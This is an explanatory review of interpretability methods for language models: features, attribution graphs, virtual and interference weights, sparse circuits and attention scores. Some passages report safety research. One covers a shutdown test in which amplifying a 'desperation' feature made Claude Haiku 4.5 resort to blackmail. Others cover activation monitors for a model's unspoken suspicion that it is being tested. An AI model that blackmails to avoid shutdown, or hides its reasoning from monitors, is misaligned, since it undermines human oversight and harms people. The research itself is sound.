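# Links between features and attention heads in language models: telling computation about a concept from a shared word pattern

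## What a link between features or attention heads is, and what it can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the numbers inside a neural network to work out which computations produce its behaviour. In language models, much of this work consists of tracing links, where one component supplies input to another or connects two places in a text. Researchers usually name these links after concepts, but the names are interpretations and can be wrong. Texts about the same concept tend to share words, phrasing and layout, so a component that detects only the words will look, on most examples, just like one that detects the concept. A link may also appear in the analysis but have no effect on what the model writes.

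### How information moves through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The model then converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

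Two types of layer alternate. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, using many units called neurons. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their own result to the stream.

What a head does has two separable parts. The first settles where it attends. From the residual vector x_i at the current position the head computes a query, and from the vector x_j at each position up to and including the current one it computes a key. The match between them is the attention score:

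score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

The matrices W_Q and W_K are learned in training. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives weights that add up to one. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Another token with a score of 4 would lower the first weight to about 0.46, although the first token and its score would be unchanged. The weights make up the attention pattern.

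The second part determines what the head copies. Two more matrices, W_V and W_O, transform the vector at each attended position, and the head adds the weighted sum of the results to the current position's stream. Interpretability researchers call the first part the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit.

In the simplest models, both circuits act directly on tokens. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and found that each head amounts to a table of three-token patterns. For example, if "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", a head can make "nes" more likely next, as in Knesset. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because the QK circuit matches "keep" with the current word ("in" or "at"), the OV circuit matches "keep" with the next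 word ("mind" or "bay"), and neither circuit uses all three words. Apart from a few heads that match on position, every link in such a model is between words, because the heads have no other information as input. In later layers of a larger model, the residual stream also holds the results of earlier layers, so a head can match on more than the words themselves. In slightly larger models, the same researchers often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

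### Features and superposition

Many neurons in a language model respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. On this view, the natural unit to link is the feature rather than the neuron. A feature is a direction in the model's activity that is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning.

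*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen in small networks trained on synthetic data. One network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero most of the time, the network stored more than two, not all at right angles. Features whose directions overlap in this way interfere with each other. If five directions share a plane at equal angles, a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours. A threshold can remove most such small values, and features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other, so the network still benefits overall from storing the extra features. But the overlap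 makes links harder to trace, because it produces some of the apparent connections between features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted that it is very unclear how much carries over from toy networks to real ones.

To separate features, researchers train a second network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of active features. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so that its features can replace the layer's neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to write the direct effect of one feature on another as the source feature's activation times a fixed connection strength, called the virtual weight. This requires holding the attention patterns fixed for a given text, so the account covers what heads carry between positions but not why they attended there. The replacement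 is also imperfect, since an 18-layer model gave the same top next token on half of a varied set of test prompts after the largest transcoder replaced its MLPs.

Several researchers now doubt that learned features are necessary for interpreting a model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the classic evidence for superposition was misread, and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main role, counting positive and negative activity separately. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in a related model have a single role or one that clearly dominates, though some have several. These results weaken the case that superposition makes neurons unreadable, but they do little to solve the naming problem, which is the same for neurons and learned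 features.

### Three readings of one link

In an invented example, a cookbook contains the sentence "Let the dough rest for an hour before you shape it", and a laboratory manual contains "Let the gel set for an hour before you load it". An early feature, F, is active at the word "before" in both. It feeds a later feature, G, which raises the probability of words for the next step. A researcher finds this pattern throughout texts on baking and biochemistry and labels the link "one step must finish before another can start".

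The label may be right, but F may equally well detect the phrase "for an hour before", which both books happen to use. Or F may be active, and even add to G, without the model's predictions depending on it. Two more sentences and one experiment would help distinguish these possibilities.

| If the link … | "Shape the dough only once it has rested" | "The shop was empty for an hour before you arrived" | Removing F |
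|---|---|---|---|
| carries the concept | F active | F inactive | changes predictions about the next step |
| detects the phrase | F inactive | F active | changes predictions wherever the phrase occurs |
| has no effect | either | either | changes nothing |

The bottom row can be true alongside either of the other two, since a feature can track a concept reliably and still have no influence on the output. The same readings apply to a head. Suppose a head attends from "shape" to "rest" and from "load" to "set". It may be matching an action to its precondition, or it may be finding the verb in any sentence that begins with "Let the".

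Finding a feature that detects a phrase is as much a discovery as finding one that represents a concept. Detecting words is also computation, and a model needs a lot of it to predict text. In one of the single-layer models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be largely copying tokens. Reporting that F detects a phrase is true and useful, but anyone who calls F a representation of sequence and precondition will wrongly expect it to respond to a rule stated in new words.

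*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes to answers on two unrelated subjects, password cracking and the authorship of the Gospels. In both cases the neuron adds the token "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. Its effect on the output is real, but the two uses share only a name. An existing automated description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, did not mention John.

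A neuron can also respond partly to spelling and partly to meaning. Cammarata describes one that at first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A test that allows only "word" or "concept" as a verdict would misdescribe this neuron.

### Four claims of rising strength

Reports of links often slide from a weak claim to a strong one without new evidence. For the invented link from F to G, the claims are:

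1. F and G are active in the same places.
2. On a given text, F contributes to G.
3. That contribution changes what the model outputs.
4. It does so because of the concept, and therefore still does so in new wording and on new topics.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out a similar ordering, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observation shows what occurs together, and intervention shows what changes when the researcher changes something. Counterfactual claims, about what would have happened in a particular instance, require still more evidence. Evidence for one level does not justify a claim at the next. Their running example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers can read refusal off that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes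 it. If altering the activations makes the model refuse, the alteration works under the tested conditions, but this does not show that it is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will hold against a new trick for getting round refusals.

Claim 1 is observational, and claim 3 needs an intervention. Claim 2 is harder to classify. A transcoder lets us calculate it exactly for the substitute network on that one text, but the original model may not work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by perturbing features and checking whether other features and the output changed as predicted from their graphs. The changes mostly matched the predictions.

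The gap between claims 3 and 4 is the easiest to overlook, because people tend to trust an experiment that changes the output. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) explains how such an experiment can mislead. When a complex behaviour nearly always comes with a recurring cue word, an SAE can keep the cue as a single feature and suppress the rest of the behaviour, which is spread over many dimensions. The resulting feature separates reasoning text from other text, and turning it up makes the model produce the cue word more often. It therefore passes tests of both association and intervention, even though it holds no information about the reasoning. In the paper's own tests, many features that other researchers would have picked out by comparing reasoning with non-reasoning text were better described as cue-word features than as reasoning features.

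More data of the same type would not help. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic requires cases in which one changes and the other does not. Similarly, if every sentence about a required wait also contains "for an hour before", a million of them leave F's label as uncertain as ten did.

Claim 4 therefore needs texts that break the usual pairing in both directions. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does this for features meant to detect relations such as causal mechanism, planning and backtracking. The feature should stay active when a passage is rewritten to keep the relation without the cue words, and become inactive when the rewrite keeps the cue words without the relation. The paper averages the two success rates into one score, which needs careful reading because a feature that is never active fails the first test completely,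 passes the second completely, and scores 50%. The controls also test only detection. The full claim would require showing that the effect on the output follows the relation too.

### What depends on the label

Interpretability research has lately moved towards uses in which a wrong label has practical consequences. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, but over the past year has turned to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems than before, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. This makes monitors that inspect internal activations more urgent. Google DeepMind's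 team made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Errors in feature labels cause errors in any monitor that relies on them. If a feature labelled "suspects a test" actually detects the layout of benchmark questions, the monitor will flag text with that layout and miss cases where the model suspects a test during ordinary-looking work.

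Newer tools describe activations directly in prose instead of labeling features, but they have a similar problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions usually get the theme right but can get specifics wrong, such as naming a king the text never mentions.

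Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for unspoken suspicion of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions mentioned such suspicion more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often once the researchers had rewritten the tests to be more realistic. This pattern would be expected if the model suspected a test, but roughly the same pattern would be expected if the activations tracked the artificial style of test prompts, since the rewriting may well have changed the style too. The researchers ran a narrower check on an early version of the model that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model assumed the user's first language was Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one such prompt, the model still answered in Russian, so the switch did not depend on that word.

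## Tracing a link between two features and checking that the model uses it

Researchers mainly link features by matching those with similar directions, calculating how much one feature contributed to another on a single prompt, or reading a fixed connection strength from the weights. A link found in any of these ways can be calculated correctly and still have no effect on what the model writes, so other studies test whether the model uses it.

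### Matching directions across layers

The cheapest method needs no text at all. For each feature, a sparse autoencoder stores the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. If a feature in layer 12 has nearly the same direction as one in layer 11, the later feature is plausibly a continuation of the earlier one. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, built chains of such matches through Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For a feature with direction f, they look for the earlier feature k with the highest cosine similarity:

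s = max over k of (f · d_k)

Here f and every candidate direction d_k are unit vectors. The score s is calculated separately against the previous layer's residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. A high score on the residual stream alone suggests that the layer just passed the feature on. If the MLP or attention output also scores high, that component probably processed an existing feature. If only the MLP or attention output scores high, that component probably created the feature. If all the scores are low, the feature's origin remains unexplained.

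To test whether the matches were causal, Laptev and colleagues removed the best-matching earlier feature while the model processed ordinary web text, and recorded whether the later feature switched off. The later feature switched off more often than when they removed a feature chosen at random from the five most similar. Removing a single match had less effect when another component also contained a match, presumably because the later feature still received input from that component.

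This method finds the same feature at two depths, but it is much less suited to finding a feature that the model uses to compute a different one. In the invented example of the cookbook and the laboratory manual, feature F (active at "before") could be the main cause of feature G (which favours words for the next step) even if their directions have nothing in common. To find that link, a researcher has to compare what F writes to the residual stream with what G reads from it.

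### An edge on one prompt

An attribution graph makes this comparison for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features take their input at a single layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but help to rebuild the MLP outputs of every layer from there on. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate output tokens and some error terms. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

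A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s. The factor w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from what s writes to what t reads, including those on which attention heads carry the information to another position.

Contributions can only be added up in this way if everything between s and t is linear, meaning that doubling the activity of s doubles its effect whatever the other features are doing. Three parts of a transformer violate this condition. The MLP layers are one, and the transcoder replaces them. The attention patterns are another, because softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores at once. The third is normalisation, which divides the residual vector by a measure of its own size before a layer reads it, so that each feature dilutes the others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore freeze the attention patterns and the divisors at the values they had on the prompt.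 What remains is addition and multiplication by constants, and the total input to t is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = sum over s of A(s→t)

Suppose feature G becomes active when its input exceeds 1.5. Feature F is active at strength 3 and its connection to G is 0.4, so the edge from F to G is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. All other sources add a total of 0.5, so G receives 1.7 and is active. Without F, it would receive only 0.5 and stay inactive. On another prompt, the heads may attend to different tokens, and the same two features may have a different edge or none.

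The transcoder does not reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, so the graph includes an error node at each layer and position that corrects the difference, making it match the original model on that prompt. Error nodes feed into features but have no inputs or interpretation, so tracing stops there. In one example, a user asks for a macro that searches for passwords, using scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, which makes it impossible to trace where the refusal came from.

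Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Their 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and two main paths remain after pruning. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour sports in general, and the other runs from the name to features about basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other path, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

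Such a graph leaves out any influence that a feature has on where heads attend. It also leaves out inactive features, although a feature may matter because something switched it off. For example, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known names suppress "can't answer" features. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, to find these suppressed features.

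The edges that do appear describe the substitute network. To see how well they predict the original model's behaviour, Ameisen and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the original model and measured the effect on other features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these effects. When they disturbed both networks in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew with each layer. An edge between neighbouring layers is therefore more reliable than a path across the whole model.

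The design of the cross-layer transcoder may also encourage a specific error, in which a direct edge in the graph stands for a longer computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) studies this with a small logical task that has a known multi-step solution. The transcoder can replace the steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that give the same outputs, and the usual penalty on active features can favour this replacement. The paper adds preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had described a possible case. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contains a long chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another. The cross-layer version moves the Copenhagen features to the first layer, and its graph no longer shows this interaction.

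The nodes can also be more like neurons than one might expect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", although on a prompt whose answer was "red", some features each stood in for several neurons.

### A weight that holds for every prompt

An attribution graph has to be rebuilt for each prompt. The virtual weight is the part of a connection that stays the same. For a cross-layer transcoder it is

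V(s, t) = (sum of what s writes at each layer before t) · (what t reads)

where the dot is the inner product of the two vectors. On any prompt, multiplying V by the activation of s gives the part of the edge that runs straight along the residual stream. The part that heads carry between positions comes on top and varies with the attention pattern.

Virtual weights have produced some convincing general accounts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8", as correct addition requires. The results were clear partly because they looked only at features active on addition problems. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature across the whole dictionary, many connected features had no clear relation to games.

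The main reason is interference between overlapping features. What one feature writes nearly always overlaps a little with what another reads, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) states that each virtual weight picks up a contribution from every overlapping feature in proportion to the overlap. Finding better features would not remove the problem, because even perfect features would pass through the same narrow stream.

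Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the effect in a small network where they knew the correct connections. They chose a sparse table of connections between 128 inputs and 128 outputs and trained the network to imitate it through a bottleneck of 16 dimensions. The virtual weights that implemented the table overlapped in size with those that were only interference, so no size cut-off could separate them. In a simpler version, they trained two networks from different random starting points. The real connections were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

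A common remedy is to weight each connection by how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions, with E[·] for the average over all tokens in a large body of text:

ERA(s, t) = E[a_s, counted only where t is active] × V(s, t)

TWERA(s, t) = (E[a_t × a_s] / E[a_t]) × V(s, t)

Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average size of the residual-stream edge across the text. The target-weighted version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often hard to interpret. It multiplies the virtual weight by the average activation of the source s, with each token weighted by the activation of the target t. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 2 to the target but a weighted average activation of only 0.001, while another has a virtual weight of 0.2 and an average of 1. Their TWERA values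 are 0.002 and 0.2, so the second source ranks higher despite its smaller virtual weight. For the "say a game name" feature, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as the connection with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

The correction has its own problems. Many tiny virtual weights get high TWERA values because their features are so often active together. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active at the same time, so the link scores low however important it is. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the ranking depends on the dataset used to count co-activation. Weighting by co-activation also makes it harder to tell concepts from wording, because two features that detect halves of the same stock phrase will be active together throughout ordinary text, and even a small connection between them will get a higher score. A high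 score is therefore partly evidence that one feature contributes to the other and partly evidence of the weaker claim that they occur together.

### The largest weight from "IN"

Until 2026, researchers had mostly inferred interference from connections that looked odd. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified individual interference weights in a trained transformer and measured their effect on its predictions. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million weights in six families, including weights from input tokens to output tokens and weights that set the attention scores.

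The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter, which appears in capitals in the titles of some academic papers. Given the text up to "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Its prediction is the sum of three paths. The direct path from the current token and its position scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest total because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

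The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output token is to "utions", yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. Someone reading the weights as a program would mistake this strong, permanent connection for something the model had learned from its training text.

Turner and colleagues measure two things about each weight. The first is effectiveness, which is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. They estimate it with the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes:

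effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

The vector a lists what the weight adds to the score, or logit, of each candidate token, and p contains the model's probabilities for those tokens. Var_p(a) is the variance of a under p. Variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, and adding to the logit of a very unlikely token barely changes it. The result approximates the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the model's outputs with and without the weight.

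For a weight that affects only one output token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source, here 1 if the current token is "IN" and 0 otherwise. Take a weight of 4 towards a token that has a probability of one in a million, and a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2. Where the source is present, the first scores 0.000008 and the second 0.08, which is ten thousand times more. In the real model, other paths reliably push "utions" down, and the effectiveness of its weight is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness drops "utions" from the top of the list and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which really is the more common continuation.

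The second measure is helpfulness, the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, in units called nats. This model averages 3.38 nats on test text, against 8.32 for guessing uniformly among its 4,096 tokens. For a weight that affects one output token, helpfulness is

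helpfulness(w) = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + s × w × (1 if j is the correct token, otherwise 0)]

With a positive weight, the first term is never above zero, because removing the weight takes probability from j and gives it to the other tokens. The second term measures the harm of removing the weight when j was correct. For "utions" after "IN", the second term is always zero, so the weight can only do harm. It does very little harm, which is probably why training never removed it.

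The difference between changing a logit and changing the output also matters when interpreting other tests. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected features from their weights alone, choosing those whose top output tokens were variants of one word. They removed each feature on the text that activated it most, and compared the effect with that of removing a similarly strong feature whose top tokens did not form a coherent group. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the selected feature had the larger effect on the logit of its own top token, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1 against 0.02 to 0.13. This shows that weights can predict a direct effect on a logit. But the "utions" weight would also pass this type of test, because removing it lowers the "utions" logit by the weight's full size while leaving the prediction almost unchanged.

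### When size is a good guide, and when it is not

Large virtual weights are sometimes the important ones. The same tiny model has a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights connect it to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Those weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes their order. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights connect it to pieces of Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic pieces down the list, but some harmful weights stay near the top among the helpful ones.

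A third feature shows how misleading raw weights can be about what activates a feature. It is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in blocks of code that declare one item after another. Its largest positive weights are from positions in the text, its weight from the newline token is small, and its strongest negative weights are from other whitespace tokens. The position inputs don't matter, because the same positions send nearly opposite amounts through the attention path and cancel them. Attention to code symbols earlier in the text activates the feature. Other whitespace tokens receive about as much of this input as newlines do, but their negative weights keep the feature off. Effectiveness ranked these negative weights highest, revealing an inhibitory link that co-activation would probably have missed.

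Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the range of effectiveness and measured the helpfulness of each over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, and those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the top helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A very high effectiveness score is therefore good evidence that a weight is useful to the model, but a weight with a moderate score could be either helpful or harmful.

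Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Choosing which weights to remove by raw size gave far worse results. But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, some 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number, badly damaged performance.

Better scoring would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although most by tiny amounts. Keeping the top 2.43% of weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, but preserving 99% would take 13.6%. These figures don't account for the effect of removing many weights together. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections if described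 in other units, such as parts of speech. Nobody has yet found such units for this model.

These methods are hard to apply to large models. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form hundreds of trillions of pairs. Measuring helpfulness means removing weights one at a time and running the model on enough text to detect a tiny average effect, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues found that this took too much computation to do for every weight, even with one layer. Effectiveness takes less computation to measure for weights that lead directly to output tokens, but measuring it does not scale well for the other families. For large models, they suggest developing substitutes that take little computation, such as ERA and TWERA, which gave similar rankings to effectiveness in their tests.

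It is less clear how good the substitutes are. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, rebuilt the toy model of interference and learned a score for every weight. At each training step, their method picks a random number, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. This method and a related one based on gradients recovered the real connections much better than raw size, ERA, TWERA or the frequency of co-activation. The learned-score method also judges weights in combination, which removing them one by one cannot do. The result shows that the usual substitutes can be improved on, but the toy model has only 16,384 virtual weights, so it doesn't show that the better method is practical at scale.

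### Two features for "green"

Even an imperfect ranking of connections can help distinguish features that look the same. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it directly makes more likely. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), describe two features in the middle layers of a Claude model that are both active when a user asks for the colour of grass in one word. Both activate most on code that mentions green, and both directly make words for green more likely. Suppressing the first feature leaves the answer as "Green", while suppressing the second changes it to "Red".

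The first feature's strongest downstream connections, ranked by TWERA, are to features for hex colour codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. The second connects to features for naming colours in various languages, including one that makes the model say "green". If this reading is right, the first feature should matter when the answer is a code. The researchers tested this on a different prompt, which asked for the hex value of green. When they suppressed the first feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

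A broader test of the approach used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one, given different information about them. The score is the right feature's position in the ranking, rescaled so that 0 means always first and 1 means always last. Random ordering would average 0.5.

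| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and favoured output tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The first row shows that the standard way of labelling features was barely better than chance at picking the one that mattered. The groups were chosen to be hard for this method, so the figure does not apply to features in general. Using downstream connections improved the average from 0.457 to 0.381, but this is weak evidence. With only ten groups, moving the right feature from last to first in a single group would improve the average by about 0.1, which is more than the entire gain. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

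The same researchers tried the idea on a well-known safety test, in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the situation as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, most led to features for discussing or describing it, and one led to features for acting on it. Amplifying that one made the model use blackmail, and amplifying the others did not. Someone who used only the top examples to choose which feature to monitor could easily have picked the wrong one. However, the downstream features' labels come from the same kind of examples, so an error in them would carry over to the new description.

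### Training models with fewer connections

Researchers can train a model to have few nonzero weights, instead of sorting useful weights from useless ones after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

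The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when all other components were fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall loss. Deleting the few components in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

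One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark, using only 12 components and 9 connections. An early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Every link is a weight in the model itself, so the explanation doesn't rely on a transcoder or frozen attention patterns.

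A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list in code with one bracket or two. Its central signal is the average of an opening-bracket detector over all the preceding text. In typical code this average follows nesting depth, so "nesting depth" is the natural label for it, but the two differ when the density of brackets doesn't match the depth. Gao and colleagues used this to predict two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a simple list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it only once. The full model made both mistakes.

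The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match frontier models. They have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change made the ordinary model more likely to write a single mark, though they call these results preliminary. A compromise that needs less computation leaves the language model as it is and restricts the transcoder, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. The post *Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders* calls its first results with this method moderately encouraging.

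A small circuit does not necessarily reflect how the model computes. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 components for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The search can therefore build a mechanism for a behaviour that the model has no reason to have.

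Circuits for sensible tasks also had problems. One head attends strongly to the name when the full model chooses a pronoun, but attends equally to every word in the extracted circuit. The circuit still performs the task because its other components respond only to names. Other components changed roles, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

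The clearest failure concerns sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …", where the right pronoun refers to the first person. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also find the right pronoun by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, one of the full models was still right 81% of the time. Drori repeated the search 100 times on that model, and many of the resulting circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun in these same-gender sentences. They used this shortcut, although the full model did not depend on it.

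Drori blames the search procedure, not sparse training. He set removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values, and he thinks averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. A reply to his post explains that the error can arise because a search with enough components to choose from can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel. The reply recommends testing a circuit against many random or deliberately unfavourable choices of what to remove. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because their pruning does not directly optimise task performance, but he had not tested this.

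## Explaining why an attention head attends where it does

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attended to one token and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". Some heads evidently copied the name forward, but the graph doesn't show which heads did this or why they attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad".

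On many prompts, where a head attends is the most interesting part of the computation. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call explaining this the core remaining problem in understanding attention. They give the example of a multiple-choice question, where the model has to attend to one of the listed answers. They had already trained transcoders that span several tokens and show what information moves between which positions. But these transcoders take their attention patterns from the original heads, so they can't explain how the patterns arise.

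### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced QK attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The method splits the attention score between two positions into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position (the query side) and one at the attended position (the key side).

With the query and key matrices combined into one, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, the score for position i attending to position j is

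score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at that layer lets us write each residual vector as a sum:

x_i = (sum over m of a_m v_m) + b + e_i

x_j = (sum over n of a_n v_n) + b + e_j

Here v_m is the direction of feature m and a_m is its activation at position i, while v_n and a_n are the same quantities for position j. The bias b is a constant that the autoencoder always adds. The error e is the part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

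score(i, j) = (sum over m and n of a_m a_n (v_mᵀ W_QK v_n)) + (all terms that contain b or e)

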